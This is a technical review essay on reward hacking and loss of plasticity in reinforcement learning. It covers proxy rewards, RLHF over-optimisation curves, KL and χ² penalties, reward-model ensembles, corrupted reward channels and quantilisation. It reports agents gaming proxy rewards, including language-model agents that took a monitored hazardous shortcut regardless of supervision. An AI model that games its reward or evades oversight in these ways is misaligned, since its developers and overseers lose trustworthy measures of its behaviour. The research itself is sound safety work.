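In one experiment, image-recognition networks learned a sequence of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. Because the tasks stayed equally hard on average, a fall in accuracy meant the networks were learning less well. They reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

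In a reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers trained a simulated ant to walk with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. When friction stayed constant, performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Even in a stationary environment, an agent's training data can change as its behaviour changes. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active.

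Falling reward can result from drift, a faulty reward signal, or a network's loss of plasticity. Training a fresh network on the same recent data, as Nikishin and colleagues did, helps to separate these explanations. If the fresh network learns well, the old one has probably lost plasticity.

Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which resets only the units that contribute least to the network's output. In one image-recognition experiment, it reset about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. Each reset unit starts with no influence on the output, so it does not disrupt existing behaviour, and the algorithm protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful.

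This, combined with a slight penalty on large weights, kept PPO improving throughout the 50-million-step run at constant friction. A penalty alone also helped, but it kept the weights too small for the ant to commit to good behaviour. Some popular training techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse.

### Does this happen to language models?

In 2024 Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic test of plasticity loss in large language models too expensive. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, ran one on smaller models, with 5 to 314 million parameters outside the embedding table. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned.

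All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest slowed right after the first cycle, while one with 83 million parameters slowed only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. Larger models slowed later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size. Models trained on a fixed mixture of languages also lost plasticity. These results come from next-word prediction in models far smaller than commercial ones, so they don't show how soon reinforcement learning would cause the same problem.

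A language model can also stop improving while its weights remain able to learn. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes models whose success rate has fallen so low that most Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) groups contain no successes and produce no update. At a success rate of 2%, this happens to 85% of groups of eight responses. Resetting dormant units would not help. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that PPO-style clipping, the number of off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data influence the loss of entropy behind this failure.

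Most recent work on continual training of language models measures forgetting rather than loss of the ability to adapt. Developers now train a model in several stages and keep revising it after release. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that they should measure forgetting across the whole process, because each stage can weaken what the model learned in earlier ones.

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found this in language and robotics models that had learned a new task equally well. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the trained model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. On-policy reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to what the model already does.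 It can still cause forgetting, as the previous section showed for RLVR. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise attributes this forgetting to interference between problems.

*Simple Recipe Works* (March 2026) reported that robot-control models built on large pretrained networks learned a sequence of tasks with little forgetting. Ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning, adjusting only a small set of added weights, often beat algorithms designed for continual learning. The paper suggests that forgetting may no longer be the main obstacle as pretrained models grow.

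In August, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a limit to this in *Taming the Implicit*, when forgetting rose sharply on successive tasks that differed greatly. This held across the reinforcement learning algorithms they tested on models that handle images and text. Their method adjusts the size of each update according to its estimated risk and chooses training examples in a similar way. It reduced forgetting by 79.8% compared with the algorithm it builds on.

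Short task sequences are also a weak test of plasticity. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) used seven tasks, whereas Dohare and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on thousands and warned that plasticity loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. A model could do well on the seven-task test and still become harder to train after years of updates.

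## Proxy rewards, written by hand and learned from people

An agent that keeps adapting will still fail if its reward favours the wrong behaviour. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Random riding rarely reaches a distant goal, so in their first experiments they added a reward for heading towards it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away from it.

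### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a short line of states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Going back and forth therefore earns 1 per round trip, and an agent that does this forever collects more than any agent that finishes.

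The remedy is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this in general. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus to every move from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns a reward of 2, but a step back now earns −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

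To see why this works for every policy, add up the discounted bonuses along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps everything cancels except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the run continues. The bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. Every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If runs can end, the designer sets the potential to zero at the end, because otherwise the leftover term could favour some endings over others.

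Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

A good potential estimates the state's value. If Φ(s) equalled the best achievable value V(s), shaping would make every state's value zero, and the agent would only have to learn which actions are suboptimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this bonus makes the same updates as one without it whose initial Q-values include the potentials. A bad potential, like a bad first guess, can therefore slow learning but doesn't change what the agent is learning.

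The guarantee covers only the added bonus. If the original reward is itself a proxy, shaping preserves its mistakes too.

### A boat race and nine faulty proxies

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes such a case. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, and none directly for progress. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The trained agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

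In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and then measured the true reward. For five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. For four of those five, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

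In one traffic task, the true reward penalised long journeys, but the proxy measured average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto a highway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge. If it merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 25, and the average across all 21 is 23.8. Over a kilometre, however, the average journey takes about 45 seconds if the car merges, and about 67 seconds if it is stopped and arrives after ten minutes.

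A developer who had tested only the small networks would have had little warning, because the harmful policy did not appear in a milder form first. Longer training can also make an agent more capable. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Pan and colleagues count it among the four proxies that did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

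Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 runs of the same policy. It was positive in every environment they tested except the traffic task with average speed, so the proxies were not obviously bad. The correlation was lower for trained agents than for agents early in training, though often still high. A correlation measured on one policy's behaviour is weak evidence that the proxy will track the true reward for a policy that behaves differently.

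Some results also depend on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks gave treatments that had a lower risk of dangerous blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost. A patient who cared mainly about health would have preferred the larger networks' treatments.

### When can a proxy be hacked?

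Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies could never mislead an agent. Let V_true(π) and V_proxy(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the true and the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

V_proxy(π′) > V_proxy(π) and V_true(π′) < V_true(π)

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return.

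In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it omits the kitchen, it never gives a worse combination a higher reward than a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms.

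That assumes the robot makes a definite choice. Suppose instead that an agent picks one of three actions and may randomise:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |

Among the three policies that always take the same action, the proxy is unhackable; its only error is giving Y and Z the same return. But a policy that picks X half the time and Z half the time has a higher proxy return than always picking Y (0.5 versus 0) and a lower true return (0.5 versus 0.8).

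Skalse and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable. On the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state, so it is a linear function of these visit counts. If the policies fill a region of the space of visit counts, a policy inside that region can be changed slightly in any direction. Some small change will then raise one return and lower the other, unless one return is constant or both rise fastest in the same direction.

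Keeping only policies with nearly the highest proxy return doesn't help, because these also fill a small region. In the table, picking X 90% of the time and Y otherwise gives a proxy return of 0.90 and a true return of 0.98. Picking X 91% of the time and Z otherwise gives 0.91 for both. The worse policy again has the higher proxy return, but the loss is now only 0.07, and an agent that fully maximised the proxy would always choose X, which is also the best choice under the true reward. A reward can therefore be hackable without hacking being certain or severe.

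Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies, such as all those that never randomise, does help, at least in theory. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. Any two points lie on a line, so a set of only two policies never meets this condition. The same paper considers agents that train in a simulator whose transition rule is wrong, even if its rewards are right. For these agents, a finite set of policies no longer guarantees that a harmless approximation exists.

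Neural networks fall between these cases. Their probabilities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many policies. But a language model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so its policies don't fill a region of the kind the theorem requires. Skalse and colleagues give one infinite set of this type with an unhackable pair and one where the same construction fails. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should separately validate a policy before deploying it. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts any misordered pair, including pairs that training would never reach.

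*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a weaker test that applies the definition to only two policies, the trained policy and a reference policy. The rewards are then hackable only if one policy has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training made the system worse than the one they started with.

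### Rewards learned from comparisons

OpenAI had suggested human feedback as a way to stop the boat from circling. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that it could work on a useful scale. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the model's output. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without a hand-written reward.

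The reward model gives each clip or answer a score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's score is 2 higher than the other option's, the predicted chance that people choose A is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If raters record the opposite of their choice one time in ten, the 88% becomes 80% and the fitted difference shrinks from 2 to about 1.4. A still ranks above B. A shared preference for longer answers is a systematic error, so extra comparisons from the same raters don't remove it.

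Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same method to language models, with pairs of answers in place of clips.

### Why training leaves the reward model's data behind

The comparisons usually show answers the model wrote before training, and the reward model is most accurate on answers like these. It also scores any other text, but its training data has no comparisons to check those scores against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score.

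Optimisation does this because it selects for high scores, and a high score can come from a good answer or from a large error. Suppose familiar answers have true values between −1 and 1, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. Unfamiliar answers are all worth −1, but the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. The average unfamiliar answer scores −1, and a spot check would find nothing wrong. But among 1,000 unfamiliar answers, the largest error is typically about 6.5, so the top score is about 5.5, far above that of any familiar answer. The same selection effect makes Q-learning's maximum too high, but here the errors are fixed in the reward model, so sampling the same answer again doesn't average them out.

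The true value falls only if the errors are larger or different on unfamiliar answers. If true values and errors were independent and both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an answer that scored 4 would have an expected true value of 2, and one that scored 6 would have 3. Optimisation would then raise the expected true value by half as much as the score, and would never lower it.

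Pan and colleagues list several early experiments that showed actual harm. Christiano's agent learned in Pong to hit the ball back and forth without winning the point. In 2018 Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained Atari agents against a reward model they had stopped updating, and the agents ended up with high predicted scores but low real ones. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues found that optimising a learned reward too far produced summaries that people judged to be worse.

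### The over-optimisation curves

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how the true reward rises and falls. Asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

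They plotted the scores against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like a distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-n sampling, in which the program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was R(d) = d (α − βd).

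The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope, α − β ln d − β, is zero. That gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = βd*

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.79 when d* = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20. The gain falls to 1.35 at d = 8 and to zero at about d = 12.2, a KL divergence of about 148. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the one it started from, though the proxy score can keep rising throughout.

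The peak's position is very sensitive to the constants. Raising β from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the best KL divergence from 20 to 7.4. A developer who assumed 0.4 when the true value was 0.5, and so stopped at 20, would gain 1.12 instead of the 1.36 at the peak. The loss is moderate because the curve is fairly flat near the peak, but a developer can't find the peak from the proxy score alone.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training, when more capable ones may have diverged further. This may explain the apparent conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger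 agents did more harm.

The gold score also comes from a model rather than from human judges, so the proxies learned from labels without human inconsistency. The gold and proxy models were both language models and may have shared some blind spots. Stiennon and colleagues' result with human judges supports the general shape of the curve but not its exact formula.

### KL penalties

The standard precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from the initial model. Training then maximises

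average reward − λ × KL(trained policy, initial policy)

For a given prompt, the best policy under this objective multiplies the initial probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one bad answer has an initial probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 20, while all others score 0. At λ = 2, its probability rises to about 2%. At λ = 1, it rises to 99.8%. How much the penalty limits the effect of such an error therefore depends on λ, which the developer has to choose without knowing the size of the error.

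Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score at that divergence. In their experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

The penalty can fail altogether if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than exponentially as x grows. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso analysed this case in 2024. Suppose the chance is 1/x². Answers with an error above 10,000 then appear once in 100 million. If training raises their probability to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. If training instead raises the probability of errors above a million to one in 100,000, the score rises by the same amount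 with a KL divergence of about 0.00015. Because still larger errors reduce the divergence further, no fixed λ makes the penalty outweigh the gain in score. Nearly all answers stay as they were, so the true value hardly changes while the score rises.

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, loosening the penalty brings real improvement. The independence assumption excludes errors such as those caused by raters' preference for length. The open reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so their result about heavy-tailed errors is more a warning about future reward sources than an explanation of the failures researchers had already observed.

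### Correlated proxies

In 2024, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed defining reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the model before RLHF. Under their definition, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimising this proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the reference. This definition fits Pan and colleagues' observation that proxies failed despite a positive correlation.

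The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let c be their correlation. The proxy can then be written as

proxy = c × true + √(1 − c²) × rest

where the rest has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward under the reference policy. A new policy visits states and actions in different proportions. The chi-squared divergence χ² between the new and old proportions limits how much this can raise the average of the rest, to √χ² at most. Therefore

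gain in true reward ≥ [ gain in proxy − √((1 − c²) χ²) ] / c

Suppose c = 0.8. If the proxy gains 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward gains at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the proxy gains 1.2 and χ² is 4, the guaranteed gain is zero. Hacking becomes possible when the policy moves further for a small increase in the proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the χ² divergence between the trained and reference policies' distributions of visited states and actions, instead of the KL divergence between their action probabilities. The two divergences can differ greatly. Suppose a reference driving policy turns onto a side road at the first of 1,000 steps 1% of the time, the trained policy does so 90% of the time, and the two policies otherwise act alike. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is 3.8 at the first step, or 0.004 when averaged over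 the run. But the side road accounts for 90% of the states visited instead of 1%, so χ² is about 80. At c = 0.8, the proxy would have to gain more than 5.4 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement.

In their experiments, this penalty prevented hacking better than the usual one in four realistic settings, including RLHF. But it requires an additional network to estimate how often each policy visits each kind of state, and its guarantee depends on c, which can't be measured without some observations of the true reward. A penalty of this kind also keeps the agent near the reference policy, so a poor reference limits how good the result can be.

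### Ensembles and new comparisons

Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit by using an ensemble of several separately trained reward models. If five models score an answer 9, 2, 1, 3 and 2, the first has probably made an error, and an agent rewarded with the lowest score gets 1. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues tested this in a set-up modelled on Gao's, including a version with a quarter of the labels flipped. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models, almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling. Both methods also reduced it with PPO, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

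Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported more mixed results later that year. Ensembles helped more when their members came from separately pretrained models than when only the fine-tuning differed. But some forms of hacking persisted in both cases because all the members made the same mistake. If every model adds 3 points for length, the lowest score still includes those 3 points. Disagreement reveals errors that vary between models, but not errors that all the models learn from the raters' shared habits.

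New comparisons can correct shared errors if the raters notice them. After some training, the developer collects judgements on the policy's current answers and uses them to update the reward model, so that it has data on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Christiano's team already did this, and the Pong agent failed when they used only comparisons collected at the start. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week. New comparisons cost money and take time, and they help less if the policy has learned to mislead the raters.

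In 2025 Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied this cycle with simulated raters. Over-optimisation decreased each round as the reward models came closer to the raters' preferences, but the gains also got smaller. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover.

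### Tests on newer models and methods

Some newer methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found that quality still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, sometimes within the first pass through the training data. Their largest model had about 7 billion parameters, so the result extends Gao's curve to other algorithms but not to much larger models.

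In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested newer models on text versions of small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers designed in 2017. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden one that measures what the designer wants. In one world, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area that a supervisor sometimes watches. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 in hidden reward.

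Another of the worlds imitates the CoastRunners boat race. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one tile to collect its reward, while a Qwen3 reasoning model completed laps. The looping model averaged 9.4 in observed reward and the lapping model 24.1, so looping, unlike in CoastRunners, was a poor strategy even for earning the proxy reward. The prompts also left out the goal and the reward rules. When the researchers told another Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so part of what looked like hacking was a failure to understand the task.

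Çağatan and Zhao then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Training widened the gap between observed and hidden reward at every size, and entropy bonuses, different prompts and finer credit assignment did not close it. Çağatan and Zhao think this happened because the models settled on strategies that earned reward early, before they had tried the safer ones. The result supports Pan and colleagues' general finding with a different kind of agent. The experiment doesn't test Gao's formula, because the rewards in these worlds are fixed rules and there is no learned reward model that could become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

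## Corrupted reward signals: what can be corrected

KL penalties and ensembles limit how far an agent can exploit a wrong reward, but they don't recover the right one. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (Everitt et al., 2017) proves that no agent can do this in general from the rewards it observes. "Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards" (Wang et al., 2020) gives a short formula that recovers the true reward on average. The two results are compatible because the first allows the error to depend on the state in any way, while the second assumes random errors whose rates are known or can be estimated.

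### Two worlds that look the same

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds to the Markov decision process a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward regardless of the true one. The definition also covers the CoastRunners boat race and an agent that takes control of its own reward channel.

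Suppose the robot can spend each of 100 steps in the kitchen or the shower, and observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. These observations fit at least two worlds:

| Room | Observed reward | True reward, world 1 | True reward, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world 1 the sensor is accurate, and in world 2 it reverses every reward. The best policy is to stay in the shower in world 1 and in the kitchen in world 2. But the robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends k steps in the shower, it earns a true reward of k in world 1 and 100 − k in world 2. Its regret is 100 − k in world 1 and k in world 2, so in one of them it is at least 50, half the regret of the worst possible policy.

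The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any corruption is possible, every environment has a counterpart that produces the same observations but replaces each true reward r with 1 − r. No amount of data can distinguish the two, so every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can fail almost completely even if it assumes that only a few states are corrupt and treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones. Suppose 100 states might be corrupt, and at most two of them are. After visiting them all, the agent stays in the state it believes is best. But its observations are also consistent with that state having a true reward of only 0.01 and the state that looked worst having a true reward of 1, in which case the agent loses 0.99 per step forever. This is a worst case,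 and an agent whose initial beliefs match the worlds it meets would still do as well as possible on average.

### Reward information from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no other observation can contradict a corrupt one. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. If the agent observes rewards of (0, 1), the true rewards could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt.

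Now suppose the agent receives reports about both states wherever it is, and in each place the reports are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second. These must be the true rewards, because otherwise both places would be giving corrupt reports.

Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled feedback for settings where the agent can get reports about a state's reward from other states. They proved that the agent can learn every true reward if it can reach every state and if it can get reports about each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If q is 3, reports from seven states are enough, because at least four are correct and the agent can take a majority vote. Under these conditions, the agent's average regret per step falls to zero. Their bound on the learning time is finite but very loose. For 10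 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 5, it is about 21 billion steps.

The guarantee assumes that errors depend on where the agent receives a report, not on which state the report describes. This is plausible for a faulty sensor. But if a supervisor wrongly approves of showers, the robot will receive the same wrong report in every room, and a majority vote will reproduce the error. Everitt and colleagues suggest that careful human evaluations could meet the conditions if the agent receives them back in the lab. Watching a person act may not meet them, because the person's choices mainly reveal the value of nearby states.

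### Choosing at random among good options

When no such reports are available, the agent can pick at random from its best options instead of relying on the single highest reward. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilisation, in 2016. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits all N states, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one at random and stays there.

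They assume that at most q states are corrupt and that good states are common, with at least a share 1 − δ of all states worth δ or more. The list then has at least (1 − δ)N states, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most q/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise the agent earns at least δ per step, and its average true reward is at least

δ [ 1 − q / ((1 − δ)N) ]

If q of the N states are corrupt, the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which guarantees a reward of at least (1 − √(q/N))². With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and the guaranteed reward is about 0.94. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward might earn no reward.

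Randomisation helps only if the agent chooses randomly between sources of reward rather than between actions. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state worth 0.99, and 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state, which appears to be worth 1 but is worth 0. A random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, so the randomness in epsilon-greedy doesn't help. A quantiliser that chooses randomly between the two states picks the uncorrupted one half the time.

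Everitt and colleagues compared Q-learning with a quantiliser on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, Q-learning averaged 0.92 in observed reward and 0.01 in true reward. A quantiliser with a threshold of 0.8 had the same average observed reward but averaged 0.77 in true reward. Results varied widely between runs because a run that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. With only one goal tile, the same quantiliser averaged 0.05 in true reward, although an even choice between the goal tile and the corrupt tile should give about 0.45. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the average to 0.38.

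A more general quantiliser draws from the top share of a base distribution, such as the actions a trusted policy would take. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drawing from the top 10% can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. In the previous section, a mistaken score of 20 raised a bad answer's probability from one in a million to 99.8% under a weak KL penalty. Drawing from the top 10% would raise it to at most one in 100,000, however high the score.

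The protection quantilisers offer depends on the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open where a trustworthy one would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes the view that quantilisers would sacrifice too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. The loss should be smallest where many good options score almost as well as the best one.

### Undoing random flips

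In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) made a much stronger assumption about the error, namely that the observed reward is a randomly altered copy of the true one and that the probability of each alteration depends only on the true reward.

For rewards of 0 and 1, the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that a true 0 appears as 1, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the probability that a true 1 appears as 0. The average observed reward is FPR when the true reward is 0, and 1 − FNR when it is 1. Both cases fit one line:

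average observed reward = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × true reward

Solving for the true reward gives the correction:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

The divisor is Youden's index J. If FPR is 0.1 and FNR is 0.2, J is 0.7. An observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7 ≈ −0.14. The averages are then correct:

- True reward 1: 0.8 × 1.286 + 0.2 × (−0.143) = 1
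- True reward 0: 0.1 × 1.286 + 0.9 × (−0.143) = 0

Because the corrected reward equals the true reward on average for every state and action, Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the correct values under its usual conditions. With more than two reward levels, the flip probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, and the correction multiplies the list of possible rewards by the inverse of that matrix.

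Dividing by a small J magnifies the noise. When the true reward is 1, the variance of the corrected reward is FNR(1 − FNR)/J². If both error rates are 10%, this is 0.14. It rises to 1.3 at 30%, 25 at 45% and 625 at 49%. At 50%, J is zero and the observed reward contains no information about the true one. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples grows with 1/J², so it is about twice as large at J = 0.7 as at J = 1, and 100 times as large at J = 0.1. Leaving the reward uncorrected doesn't avoid the need for more samples, because the average gap between good and bad outcomes then shrinks to J.

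### When the correction changes the best policy

The correction does not change which policy is best if rewards are 0 or 1, J is positive, and runs never end. In that case, the errors multiply every policy's return by J and add the same constant to each, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

With three reward levels, random errors can change the ranking of actions. Suppose action A always earns 2, but the sensor records 0 in 60% of cases, while action B earns 1 and the sensor records it correctly. A then averages 0.8 and looks worse than B. If a true reward of 0 is always recorded correctly, the correction turns each observed 2 into 5, so A averages 0.4 × 5 = 2.

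Errors can also change the best policy when the agent affects how long a run lasts. In CartPole, each step earns 1 until the pole falls or the run reaches 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. If 70% change, the average observed reward is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 per step, so an agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. DQN's scores fit this explanation:

| Error rate | Uncorrected | Corrected, known rates | Corrected, estimated rates |
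|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 187.2 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| 30% | 173.4 | 175.3 | 186.7 |
| 70% | 17.2 | 185.8 | 189.3 |

On five Atari games, correcting rewards using known error rates raised PPO's average score by 70% at an error rate of 10% and by 120% at 30%. With estimated rates, the reported gains were 85% and 81%. Correction did not help in every game. In Seaquest at a 30% error rate, PPO scored 262 with estimated rates and 409 without correction.

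### Estimating the rates without true rewards

To estimate the flip rates, Wang and colleagues group the observed rewards by state and action and take the most common value in each group as the true reward. The estimated error rate is the share of observations that differ from that value. If an action in a given state has produced 80 ones and 20 zeros, the inferred true reward is 1 and the estimated false negative rate is 20%. They then pool these estimates across all states and actions.

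This works only if the true reward for each state and action is fixed. An action that really succeeds 80% of the time produces the same record as one that always succeeds but loses 20% of its rewards to error. The agent must also see the same state repeatedly, so the Atari experiments treated neighbouring frames as one state.
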